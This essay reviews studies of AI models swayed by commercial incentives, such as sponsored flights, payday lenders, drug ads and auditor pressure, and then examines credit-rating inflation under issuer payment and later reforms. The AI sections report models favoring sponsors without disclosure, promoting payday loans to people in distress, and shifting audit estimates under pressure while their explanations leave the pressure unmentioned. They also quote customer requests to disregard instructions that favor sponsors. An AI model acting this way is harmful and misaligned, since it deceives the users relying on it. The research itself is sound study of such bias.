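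Other customers were short of money for rent, insulin or a car repair, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make small, short-term loans at very high cost. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the lenders in at most 1% of replies. Every other model in this test recommended them more than 60% of the time, even though the prompt gave an easy reason to decline. These results suggest that a model can be able to follow sponsorship instructions and still refuse a harmful one, but deployers can't assume theirs will.

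### Asking for a table

Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53.0%.

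The other main findings also held. All ten open-weight models recommended the expensive flight more often to well-off customers. When these models mentioned a sponsor unprompted, they described it more favorably 52% of the time and failed to disclose the sponsorship 72% of the time. The size of the commission again made little difference. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed how often it recommended the expensive flight by no more than 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80.

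One of the claimed matches is weaker than it looks. Maier and colleagues report an α of 0.81 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and call it close to the original 0.86. Their figure is in log-odds, equivalent to a probability of 69%. If the original figure is already a probability, the two results differ by 17 percentage points. The team also found that small differences in automated scoring could change a reported rate by tens of percentage points, so the exact percentages in both studies are less reliable than the general pattern.

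Their main addition was to let the customer push back. They added one of four short requests to the customer's message and left the system prompt alone.

| What the customer asked for | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| No special request | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favor sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
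| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Asking for a table worked best, but the prompt also included an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction worked almost as well without the table, so the experiment can't show how much the table contributed. Asking the model to act as an independent adviser was the least reliable approach. Gemma 4 E4B still recommended the sponsor as often as before.

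A customer's request lowered GPT-4o's rate more than an instruction from the website did. When the researchers used the website's system prompt to tell GPT-4o to act only for the customer, the rate fell from 45% to 26%. The customer's request for a table reduced it to zero. The comparison is a little unfair because the website's instruction didn't mention price.

People who chat with a travel assistant could use this trick if they knew about it, but readers of a hotel summary usually can't, because the deployer wrote the prompt and generated the text beforehand. A summary also has no clear benchmark like the cheapest flight, since no single number in 200 reviews determines how much space to give the breakfast and how much to give the mold.

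The ten open-weight models promoted a payday lender in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200. The researchers counted any reply that named a lender or mentioned payday loans as promotion, even if it warned against them, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the count by less than 2%. They didn't test the four requests on payday loans. They argue that people in financial distress can't shop around, so the developer's safety training is their only protection.

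### Advertising without an instruction

A sponsor can influence a model even when nobody tells the model to favor it. Omar, Nadkarni and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai published evidence of this in *Ad-verse Effects* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, November 2026). They asked 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to choose treatments for 33 clinical cases written by physicians. Sometimes they put a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement immediately before the case, while keeping the patient and the available treatments the same.

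*AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports that models chose the advertised drug in 47.6% of responses when shown the ad, compared with 35% without it. In four cases, the rate rose from 0% to 100%. The study analyzed 258,559 responses, so the overall rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

The ad described the drug but contained no instruction to recommend it. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), an article on the French-language medical site iamedicale.org, reports that the three Gemini models shifted by more than 20 points and the OpenAI models by 3 to 18. The three most advanced Claude models, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, showed no clear effect. All the models dated from February 2026.

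The answers gave readers few clues that an ad had influenced them. In the subset where models wrote freely, 29.9% of responses mentioned the ad. Responses that chose the advertised drug repeated 52.7% of the ad's arguments, compared with 19.4% in other responses. The ads didn't clearly increase recommendations of unsuitable drugs or unproven supplements. They mostly moved the choice from one acceptable treatment to another, so a doctor reviewing a single answer would usually have had no medical reason to object. The study didn't examine whether the changed answers affected prescriptions or patients.

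A hotel's marketing text could influence a summarizer in the same way if the deployer supplied it along with the guest reviews. A hotel that paid for a richer profile would then give the model more promotional material to draw on. Nobody would have to write a biased instruction, although the deployer would have chosen to include the text. This is an inference from the drug study, which didn't involve reviews.

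Keeping advertising out of the model's input avoids this problem. OpenAI says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that its ads "don't change ChatGPT answers". This arrangement differs from the system prompts that Wu and colleagues tested.

Companies that put advertising into their chatbots' answers may see little sign of damage in their usual quality checks. For *Ads that Talk Back*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that works personalized advertisements into its replies. Prompting the model to serve ads lowered its performance by only about 2% on certain standard tests of ability.

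### Pressure from the client and from the firm

The tests so far either put the deployer's wishes in the system prompt or placed an advertisement before the question. A client might also object to a particular judgment and ask for a more favorable one. Auditing is a close parallel, because companies pay the auditors who check their accounts. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) tested how models acting as auditors respond to this kind of pressure. The experiment used recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Claude 5.5 families, in 12 configurations, some of which were the same model with a different amount of reasoning.

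Each model played a senior associate at an audit firm and reviewed the accounts of a fictional manufacturer. In one case, the manufacturer had set aside $850,000 to cover customers who might never pay, while the audit team's calculation pointed to between $1.9 million and $2 million. The model made its own estimate. It then received a message, with no new evidence, saying that someone thought the estimate was too high or too low and wanted the model to reconsider. That person was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another firm or the client's chief financial officer.

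Under auditing standards, an estimate should change only in response to new evidence. The models partly followed this rule. When Wang gave them documents supporting the client's figure at the start, nearly all of them moved their estimates substantially toward it. An objection without evidence should not have changed their estimates.

The partner's objection nevertheless shifted the average estimate in nine of the 12 settings, compared with a neutral request to confirm the figure. The colleague's and the outside reviewer's objections each did so in seven. The finance chief's push for an estimate closer to the client's own number was much less effective. The GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered their estimates in response, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in about a third of trials and the Qwen models in about a quarter.

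The models' loyalty to their own firm doesn't explain the pattern, because the outside reviewer could also get them to change their estimates. Wang concludes that the models distinguished people with a stake in the outcome from people without one. Consistent with this, the models revised their estimates less when the partner hinted at a promotion or the finance chief hinted at a job, and they called the offer a threat to their independence.

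The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 yielded to pressure almost only when someone wanted a more cautious estimate, further from the client's figure. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Google's Gemma 4 usually changed their estimates in whichever direction the partner wanted. A partner who wanted to please the client could therefore have got a lower estimate from Sonnet, but the client's own finance chief could not.

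A similar difference may exist on a review platform. A hotel that asked the summarizer directly for kinder wording would resemble the finance chief, and a current model might well refuse. An account manager who passed on the same request as an internal correction would be more like the partner, and the model would have less reason to suspect that the request served the client. A platform that trained its model to resist clients would still have to guard against requests relayed by its own staff.

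The models' explanations might not reveal such a request, so an investigator would need to see the message itself. When the models changed an estimate, they usually justified the new figure from the case materials, and only a minority of their explanations mentioned the person who had objected.

Wang's result is hard to apply to summaries with confidence, though, because auditing has well-known rules about independence. In the flight experiment, most models favored the airlines even though the prompts called them sponsors. A model may treat a payment as a threat to its judgment when it acts as an auditor but as ordinary business when it acts as a booking assistant. Summarizing hotels seems closer to booking than to auditing.

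### From recommendations to summaries

A customer could notice a model favoring the airline, because it recommended a ticket at about twice the price. Favoritism may be harder to notice in a summary of a single hotel, because the reader sees no rival hotel or price difference. The model might write "friendly staff" where the reviews support "mostly friendly staff", and many readers would accept either. The drug study gives some reason to think that models are easy to sway in such close cases, since the ads shifted their choices among treatments that were all defensible. The payday loan results suggest that an explicit instruction to promote can even override a serious concern. A prompt favoring clients might therefore suppress a complaint about food poisoning as well as soften one about slow service.

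The reviews could limit the effect. A summarizer's model has them in its input, usually with an instruction to reflect them, whereas the flight assistant had only two listings. Models that stated no false facts about flights would probably not claim that a hotel with mold had a clean bathroom. They could more easily mention the mold briefly, near the end, or not at all. Much also depends on when the preference is introduced. Wayfair's system picks the five most frequent aspects before the model writes the final text, so a biased instruction at that last step would have less influence than one that also governed the selection.

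These experiments show that many models will act on a commercial preference and often fail to mention it. They don't measure how much more favorable a summary would be if the model were told that the hotel was a paying partner, because none of them gave a model the same reviews with and without such a note.

Results for one model also don't reliably predict how another will behave. Under nearly the same instructions, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast behaved in almost opposite ways, and GPT-5.1 favored the sponsor more when the instructions included a sentence protecting the customer. A deployer that switches models to save money could therefore change how its summaries treat clients, even with the same prompt.

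## Why credit ratings rose when issuers paid for them

Nobody has yet tracked how a client's payments affect AI summaries over years of ordinary business. Credit ratings have a much longer record, including a few years in the 1970s when one large agency charged the companies whose debt it rated while its main rival still charged investors.

A company or government can borrow as an *issuer* of bonds, which are loans divided into pieces that investors can buy and resell. S&P, one of the largest credit rating agencies, grades bonds from AAA down to D, the grade for debt already in default. Bonds graded BBB− or better count as investment grade. A better grade usually means the issuer pays less interest.

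### From investors' money to issuers' money

White (2013) recounts in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* that John Moody published the first public bond ratings in 1909, in a manual on American railroad bonds. Moody sold the manual to investors, and the firms that became S&P and Fitch copied this arrangement, now called *investor-pays*. In 1936, US bank regulators barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative, so a poor rating could now shut an issuer out of an important market.

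Around 1970, the agencies moved to an *issuer-pays* model, in which the borrower pays to have its debt rated and everyone else sees the rating for free. S&P began charging cities and other municipal issuers in 1968. Moody's started charging companies in October 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974.

White notes that nobody has thoroughly explored why rating agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers, but considers two reasons likely. Photocopiers had become common, so one investor could buy a rating manual and share copies with others. Issuers also needed ratings to sell bonds to banks and insurers, so they had a reason to pay. An article in the magazine *Regulation* (2002) adds that the 1970 bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad made bond investors more anxious about credit quality, and issuers more willing to pay for a rating.

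People saw the conflict of interest at once. In 1968, a *New York Times* reporter asked an S&P vice president whether the fees might create one, and he said they would not. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* (Smith and Wright, 2021), which draws on the archives of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, shows that some SEC staff had doubts about the agencies. SEC investigators had learned that a division of Moody's rated Penn Central's short-term debt "prime" until three weeks before the railroad's bankruptcy, although people in the division had known by 1969 that it might fail. Several officials thought market prices would be a better guide than ratings.

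In 1975, the SEC wrote the ratings of "nationally recognized" agencies into its rules on how much capital securities firms must hold, and it soon named Moody's, S&P and Fitch as the agencies that qualified. Firms now had to consult these agencies even if they distrusted them, so an agency with a damaged reputation would lose less business than before.

### When a better grade is worth the risk

*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro 2010; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012) models the choice an agency faces. The agency announces its fee, studies the bond and shows the issuer a proposed grade. The issuer then decides whether to buy the grade and publish it. No issuer buys a bad grade, so an agency that is honest about a bad bond earns nothing from it.

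The risk to its reputation discourages an agency from *rating inflation*, which means giving ratings higher than the credit risk justifies. In the model, if an agency calls a bond good while believing it is bad, and the bond then defaults, investors ignore the agency's ratings from then on. Inflating a rating is profitable when the fee is larger than the future profit the agency can expect to lose.

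Suppose an agency earns an extra fee of 100 by inflating a grade but would lose 1,500 in future profit if investors caught it. Inflating the grade is profitable on average only if the chance of being caught is below about 6.7%. At 5%, the expected loss is 75 and the agency gains 25 on average, while at 10% the expected loss is 150 and it loses 50.

In the model, the agency inflates when

f > e × p × R.

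An agency that inflates a bond's rating earns a fee but risks losing future profit if it is caught. Suppose the agency is right 80% of the time when it privately judges a bond to be bad, and a bad bond has a 12.5% chance of defaulting. The agency's chance of getting caught is then 10%. If an economic boom halves the default risk to 6.25%, the chance of getting caught falls to 5%, and an agency that was honest last year may now gain by inflating. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect ratings to be inflated most in good times.

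They assume that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied, and admit this is somewhat extreme. A real agency can say it made an honest mistake, which makes punishment less likely and inflating ratings more attractive.

The size of the fee depends on how many investors believe what they read. The model has sophisticated investors, who understand the agency's incentives, and trusting investors, who take its grades at face value. A fund manager whose pay barely depends on how the bonds perform might be one of the trusting ones. Suppose each trusting investor would buy two units of a top-rated bond at 200 apiece, while without a rating every investor would buy one unit at 100. Sophisticated investors refuse the higher price. If a share *a* of investors is trusting, the inflated grade raises the issuer's revenue per investor from 100 to 400*a*, and the most it would pay for the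 grade is

f = 400*a* − 100.

This comes to 60 if 40% of investors are trusting, 100 if half are, and 140 if 60% are. With an expected loss of 75, the agency would inflate the rating in the last two cases but not in the first. The agency also has more reason to please an issuer that sells large amounts of debt or returns often, because that issuer brings in more fees.

Competition between agencies doesn't necessarily help. When a second agency enters the model, each good grade is worth less to the issuer, which lowers the fee for inflating. But an agency that shares the market has less future profit to lose by inflating. A second agency also lets an issuer seek more than one opinion and buy the most favorable, a practice called *rating shopping*. Bolton and colleagues find that two agencies often serve the market worse than one, mainly because of rating shopping.

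Ratings shopping, in which an issuer collects several ratings and publishes only the highest, can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) assumes that each agency's ratings are correct on average. Suppose a bond deserves a 10, and two agencies each independently have an equal chance of rating it 9 or 11. The higher rating is 11 three times out of four, so the published ratings average 10.5. With three agencies, they average 10.75.

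The size of the effect depends on how much the agencies disagree. If their scores were 9.9 or 10.1 instead, shopping between two agencies would add only 0.05. An issuer of a simple bond therefore does better to publish both grades, because investors pay more when they are less uncertain. If an asset is complex enough, publishing only the better grade is more profitable. An issuer that plans to shop may even prefer a more complex asset, because its grades will vary more.

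Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that issuer payment, which began in the early 1970s, caused little visible trouble for three decades partly because ordinary bonds left little room for disagreement. The securities that spread after 2000 were much harder to grade, and investors who relied on past experience had no reason to expect biased ratings. Having investors pay again would remove the bias, but each investor would rather use a rating that someone else had bought, so the market for ratings could collapse. The agencies had faced a similar threat when photocopiers made it easy for investors to share ratings.

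### What happened when S&P switched

In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Until July 1974, Moody's charged issuers while S&P charged investors, and Moody's gave the higher ratings. After S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

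Ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

Using Moody's as a benchmark rules out some other explanations. If the economy had improved or investors had become more relaxed about risk, Moody's grades for the same bonds should have risen too. The benchmark can't rule out other changes inside S&P in 1974, such as new staff or a new method. But S&P's grades rose only for bonds where the conflict was greater, either because the issuer probably paid higher fees or because its credit was weaker and it had more to gain. A general change of method would probably have affected other bonds too.

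The comparison also doesn't show which grades were right. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974 rather than too generous afterward. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) makes a similar argument, that an issuer with a contract has more reason to share confidential information, such as forecasts or plans, with the agency. The agency might then give a higher grade because it has learned something good about the company.

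Bonsall tested this by looking at what happened to the companies and their bonds. When an issuer-paid agency was more optimistic, the company later earned higher profits. Differences between issuer-paid and investor-paid grades were associated with smaller gaps between bonds' buying and selling prices, a sign that traders worried less about what they didn't know. After the agencies began charging issuers, their default predictions became more accurate and timely relative to those of agencies that still charged investors.

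The new revenue also paid for more analysis. The economic historian Richard Sylla, whose work Smith and Wright summarize, found that the leading agencies had only a handful of analysts before issuers started paying for ratings. By 1995, S&P employed 800 and Moody's 560.

Bonsall's evidence seriously challenges the idea that the higher grades were simply favors, because it rests on defaults, which neither the agency nor the issuer can argue away. But ratings can become more informative and more inflated at the same time. Suppose an agency used to confuse BBB companies with BB ones, and now tells them apart perfectly but grades all of them one step too high. It now predicts better which companies will default, but it understates the risk of every one. Both papers could therefore be right, since Jiang and colleagues measured how high the grades were, while Bonsall mainly measured how informative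 they were.

### Bundled loans and top grades

Much of the later evidence comes from collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which were at the center of the 2008 financial crisis. To make one, a bank pools loans or bonds and sells claims on the payments in layers called tranches. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) explains that losses fall first on the lowest tranche and reach the next only after the lowest is wiped out. If a $100 million pool has a top tranche of $75 million, investors in that tranche lose nothing unless the pool loses more than $25 million, so their claim can earn an AAA rating even if most of the loans in the pool could not.

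The agency therefore mainly decides how large the AAA tranche may be. A larger tranche is worth more to the bank because investors accept less interest on AAA debt. The size depends heavily on how likely the loans are to default together, which is hard to estimate. Banks could also run the agencies' software before asking for a rating, and change the deal if they didn't like the result.

In 2007 and 2008, Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of CDOs and similar products, nearly a third of which had been rated AAA. Bad luck and bad models explain part of this. Benmelech and Dlugosz blame statistical models that failed to allow for many borrowers defaulting together in a weak economy, an error that agencies could make no matter who paid them.

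Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, separated the results of a rating agency's model from what people did with them. Using data from one of the three main agencies on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, they compared the share of each deal that qualified for AAA under the agency's model with the share that actually received the grade. They call the difference an adjustment.

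The agency raised the AAA share above the model's result for 84% of the deals, and its adjustments averaged 12.1 percentage points. On a $500 million CDO, an adjustment of that size would turn about $60 million of lower-grade debt into AAA. The deals that did worst in the model gained the most. In the bottom fifth, the agency raised the AAA share from the model's 42.6% to 69.4%. In the top fifth, the model's share was about 85%, and the agency changed almost nothing.

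Griffin and Tang checked several good reasons analysts might have had to overrule the model, including the experience of the CDO's manager and whether the deal carried insurance, but none explained the adjustments. Deals with larger adjustments also had more downgrades by July 2009, so the analysts' judgment seems to have made the ratings worse.

The agency also applied its default standards leniently. Before April 2007, more than nine in ten of the AAA tranches met only the standard for AA, one category lower. Griffin and Tang estimate that if the agency had followed both its model and its published standards, the AAA tranches would have earned BBB on average, and the CDOs would have been worth about $86 billion less in total.

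This design shows that people at the agency raised the grades, but not why. Every issuer in the sample paid, so there are no unpaid ratings for comparison. The model's ratings may also have been too high, in which case the adjustments understate the problem.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2012), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, compared agencies to test two explanations for inflated ratings. If issuers were shopping among honest agencies, a CDO with only one rating should be more suspect than one with two, since the issuer may have hidden a worse opinion. If agencies were catering, meaning that they knowingly relaxed their standards to win or keep business, a second AAA rating would offer little reassurance, because the second agency may have given it only to match the first.

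Their sample of 2,790 CDOs fits catering better than shopping. AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P were more likely to default than those rated by only one. Issuers also can't have shopped very selectively, since both agencies rated 84.7% of the AAA debt that either one rated.

Griffin and colleagues had Moody's and S&P's working assumptions for 724 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of how likely the loans were to default differed by 30.3% on average, and their estimates of how closely the defaults would be linked differed by 57.6%. Yet they typically approved AAA tranches of identical size. When Moody's assumptions allowed 10% more AAA debt than S&P's did, S&P approved about 4% more than its own model supported.

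The agencies' later downgrades suggest that they believed their original numbers. When S&P was initially more pessimistic than Moody's about a CDO, it later downgraded that CDO further than Moody's did, and Moody's downgraded further when it had been the more pessimistic agency. This pattern is some of the clearest evidence that agencies overrode their own judgment. However, banks may also have sought two ratings for their riskier deals, which would be a separate reason for those deals to default more often.

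Other evidence suggests that issuers did some shopping for ratings. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded later. But more than 80% of the tranches they studied had two or three ratings, and Griffin and colleagues object that the study's downgrade data stop in January 2008, before most of the collapse.

### Competition and other business

Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds responded similarly to competition. Becker and Milbourn (2011) studied the growth of Fitch, the third-largest agency, by comparing industries where it gained market share at different rates. Where Fitch grew, the quality of Moody's and S&P's ratings fell because, in Griffin and colleagues' summary, the two older agencies inflated their grades. Becker and Milbourn found no support for ratings shopping as the cause. Comparing industries removes any trend that affected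 all ratings equally, but it can't fully rule out that Fitch expanded fastest in industries where ratings were already becoming less reliable.

Payments for other services can matter as much as the rating fee. Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, studied agencies in India that also sold services such as consulting to the companies they rated. An agency gave companies that bought its other services higher grades than rival agencies gave them. The buyers also defaulted more often than other companies with the same grade, which is evidence against the idea that the agency just knew them better. But some companies may have bought from an agency that already favored them, so the payments may not have caused all of the difference. OpenTable's software fees from restaurants are a similar second source of income.

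An agency's owners may also influence its ratings. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, looked at companies in which Moody's two largest shareholders had invested. Moody's rated the important ones more favorably than S&P did, and the gap grew with the size and duration of the investment. Both agencies charged issuers, so the rating fee alone can't explain the difference.

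### Inflation after the crisis and who pays for it

The agencies have argued that they failed only on complicated products such as CDOs. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, *Journal of Financial and Quantitative Analysis*, 2025) tested this on a simpler product, company loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating.

In 2005, for example, Disney arranged a $2.25 billion credit line whose interest rate depended on its S&P grade. If S&P lowered the grade from A+ to A, the rate would stay the same. If S&P lowered it one step further, to A−, the rate would rise by one basis point, costing Disney up to $225,000 a year. Both downgrades are one step, and an agency that looked only at credit risk would ignore the fact that only the second costs its client money.

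Herpfer and Maturana examined 1,988 such loans arranged for 510 companies between 2000 and 2016. The agencies downgraded a borrower in about 2.6% of quarters. When a downgrade would have cost the borrower one standard deviation more, the chance of a downgrade fell by 0.67 percentage points, or about one-fourth. The downgrades that did occur came later. The agencies were more reluctant to downgrade clients likely to bring in more revenue, and when their own rating determined the interest rate.

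Companies that expect to do well might choose loans with steep penalties for downgrades, and that alone would make their downgrades rarer. Herpfer and Maturana therefore also compared the same loan at different times, as the cost of the next downgrade changed, and found a larger effect. They found no such pattern in loans whose interest depended on accounting figures instead of ratings. The results show that agencies took account of a client's costs when they were supposed to ignore them, but not what an investor-paid agency would have done, because every borrower in the study paid for its rating.

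S&P and Moody's later settled with the US government over their ratings of mortgage products and renewed their commitment to quality. Herpfer and Maturana found no sign that the settlements changed how the agencies treated these loans. The pattern stayed largely stable from 2001 to 2016, although Congress also tightened the rules for agencies during that period.

The banks that made the loans seem to have known about the problem. Their markup over the benchmark interest rate was about 6% larger when the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher. They were also more likely to sell these loans, and sold them sooner. The buyers, often mutual funds and other investors with less information, did not demand the same extra return. So the losses from inflated ratings probably fell mostly on the investors least able to recognize the inflation, which fits the model with trusting investors.

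### Investors who want a particular rating

Charging investors also creates conflicts, because an investor who owns a bond benefits from a high rating, while one who has bet against the company benefits from a low one. In 2013, the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones, an agency paid by its subscribers, for falsely stating that it didn't know what positions they held. In at least three cases, staff had told the founder, who was also the main analyst, which way a client had bet.

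Tang, Peytcheva and Li, in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest*, tested whether knowing a client's position affects ratings. They asked graduate business students to act as analysts, gave them the output of a rating model and told them what position an important client held. The students gave higher ratings when the client owned the company's securities and lower ones when the client had bet against it. The bias was weaker when the company's other investors were sophisticated and likely to notice. Students may be easier to sway than professionals with careers to protect, but the experiment isolates the effect of the client's position, which is rarely possible with market data.

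### How ratings differ from AI summaries

An AI summarizer can favor a hotel less visibly than a rating agency can favor a borrower. The agency grades how likely the borrower is to repay on a fixed scale, so to please a client it has to change a grade that everyone can see. A hotel summary covers many qualities that matter differently to different readers, so the summarizer can leave out one complaint without changing the overall verdict.

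Defaults eventually expose bad credit ratings, though this may take years. A hotel guest may discover an error in a summary on the first night, but few other people will hear of it. The extra commission from one flattering summary is small, but the expected loss of reputation may be close to zero. A platform with millions of summaries could therefore find it worthwhile to inflate them, even though the gain from any single hotel would not justify the effort.

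Summaries are in one respect easier to check than credit ratings, because the reviews behind them are often public, while a rating agency may rely on confidential information. The deployer can also rerun the summarizer with the client's identity hidden. But the people who rely on summaries are less equipped to check them. Banks employ analysts and adjusted their prices for inflated ratings. A traveler choosing a room for two nights has little reason to do anything similar, so a large share of readers probably trust the summaries.

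Competition also works differently for platform summaries. Three agencies dominate the ratings market, and an issuer can choose among them and decline to publish a grade it dislikes. A hotel normally can't choose who summarizes it on Booking.com or veto the text, so rating shopping has no close equivalent there. Catering, where an agency matches a competitor's more favorable rating, does have one. A hotel can move its advertising or its best rates to another site, and a platform that fears this has a reason to match the most favorable summary available elsewhere. Readers can compare summaries of the same hotel across sites, as Which? did with Tripadvisor and Google, but each site usually shows them only its own.

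## What the reforms of rating agencies and auditors changed

Congress changed the rules for US rating agencies in 2006 and again in 2010, after the financial crisis, and the European Union tightened its own in 2013. The new rules cover disclosure, contact between analysts and sales staff, and liability, but issuers still choose and pay the agency that rates them. Researchers have tested a change to this arrangement in audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat.

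### Registration in 2006

Before 2006, SEC staff decided by letter which rating agencies counted as "nationally recognized". The *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006* replaced the letters with a registration procedure. Congress had found that two agencies served the vast majority of the market, and it wanted more competition. An applicant needs three years in business and written statements from at least 10 large investors that have used its ratings for three years. The SEC normally has 90 days to either register the applicant or begin proceedings to refuse it.

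In the Act, Congress also directed the SEC to ban unfair practices that use ratings to sell other services, such as refusing to rate an issuer unless it buys something else, or changing a rating according to what the issuer buys. The Indian agencies that gave higher grades to their consulting clients illustrate the problem.

Registered rating agencies must publish their track record, their methods and their conflicts of interest. They also give the SEC a list of their 20 largest clients by revenue, but the list stays confidential, so investors can't use it to check whether the biggest clients get the most lenient ratings.

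These provisions remain in current law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78o–7*, which also bars the SEC and the states from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The SEC can punish an agency for departing from its own published procedures, but it can't order the agency to adopt stricter ones.

The financial crisis was a poor test of registration, because the SEC's rules were not due until June 2007, when the agencies had already rated many of the CDOs that later failed. But the idea that more competition would improve ratings looks doubtful, because Moody's and S&P inflated their ratings in the industries where Fitch grew.

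### Sales staff and departing analysts

The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 addressed several ways commercial interests could affect a rating analyst's judgment. A sales manager who fears losing a client may pressure the analyst, so Congress required the SEC to write rules keeping sales and marketing considerations out of ratings. The SEC can suspend or revoke a rating agency's registration if a violation affects a rating. Congress gave the SEC one year to issue the rules, but the SEC did not adopt them until August 2014, according to its *Rule 17g-5 Supporting Statement* (2019).

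The SEC used these rules against S&P in 2022, and S&P paid a $20 million penalty. In 2017, S&P had given the issuer of a mortgage security preliminary feedback that contained a calculation error. The SEC found that sales staff then pressed the analysts for several days to deliver a rating consistent with that feedback. The formal separation of sales from analysis had not stopped the pressure, but it gave the SEC a clear violation to punish.

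Analysts may also rate a company leniently because they hope to work there. Dodd-Frank therefore requires a rating agency to conduct a look-back review when someone who recently helped rate a company takes a job with it or with the bank that sold its bonds. The agency must check whether the conflict influenced any rating in the year before the move and revise the rating if necessary. It must also report many such moves to the SEC, which publishes them.

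At least half of a rating agency's directors must be independent, and some of these must be people who use ratings. Neither the independent directors' pay nor the compliance officer's can depend on the agency's business results. The compliance officer also may not rate bonds or sell services. The SEC examines every agency each year and publishes a summary of its findings. These requirements are still in the U.S. Code.

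Congress also tried to reduce the damage a bad rating can do. It told federal agencies to remove from their regulations any requirement to rely on credit ratings. Such requirements dated back to the bank rule of 1936.

### How the agencies avoided a new liability

Dodd-Frank was also supposed to make agencies legally responsible for ratings that appear in a registration statement, the document an issuer files with the SEC before selling securities to the public. Experts who let an issuer use their opinions in this document can be sued if the opinions are misleading. An SEC rule exempted the main rating agencies until Congress abolished it in July 2010.

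The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include their ratings. SEC rules required the ratings in public offerings of asset-backed securities, such as bonds backed by car loans, so issuers were briefly unable to sell new ones, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Dodd-Frank Act's Impact on Rating Agencies* (2010). The SEC gave issuers six months' relief from the requirement. In November 2010, the SEC's *Ford Motor Credit Company LLC* (2010), a staff letter to Ford's lending company, extended the relief indefinitely. Issuers could then leave the ratings out, and the agencies escaped the liability that Congress had intended.

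The relief was still in place in January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform (2022) and other signatories asked the SEC to withdraw it. They argued that it contradicted the plain language of the law. In 2010, the SEC could not enforce the law without letting the rating agencies bring a large market to a halt by withholding consent.

Other parts of Dodd-Frank did increase the agencies' legal exposure. They now face the same penalties for their statements as accounting firms and stock analysts do. The largest payments came from government lawsuits and investigations over ratings issued before the crisis. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million. Even so, Herpfer and Maturana found the agencies no less lenient afterward.

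### Lower ratings that said less

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank act on credit ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the Act and found no evidence that it had made them more accurate. After the Act, the agencies issued lower ratings and gave more false warnings, meaning poor ratings for companies that did not later default. Their downgrades also became less informative.

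The evidence against the reform is the false warnings and less informative downgrades. Lower ratings alone could have been a sign of success, since many earlier ratings were too high. Suppose an agency follows 100 struggling companies, of which five will default. If it downgrades 10 and four of them default, a downgraded company has a 40% risk of default. If the agency becomes more cautious and downgrades 30, it may catch all five defaults, but the risk for a downgraded company is then only 17%, and the number of false warnings rises from six to 25.

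Dimitrov and colleagues explain the change with a theory of reputation. An agency may face lawsuits and public anger if it gives a high rating to a company that later fails, but rarely if it is too harsh on a healthy one. Harsher penalties for overly generous ratings therefore encourage agencies to give lower ratings even when their own information is favorable. In line with this theory, the effects were stronger in industries where Fitch had a small market share and Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect.

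An economic recovery could also produce false warnings, because companies that looked weak in 2010 might survive. Dimitrov and colleagues found that the business cycle did not explain their results. But they studied ordinary corporate bonds, so their findings don't show how Dodd-Frank affected the ratings of CDOs and similar products, which had been the most inflated.

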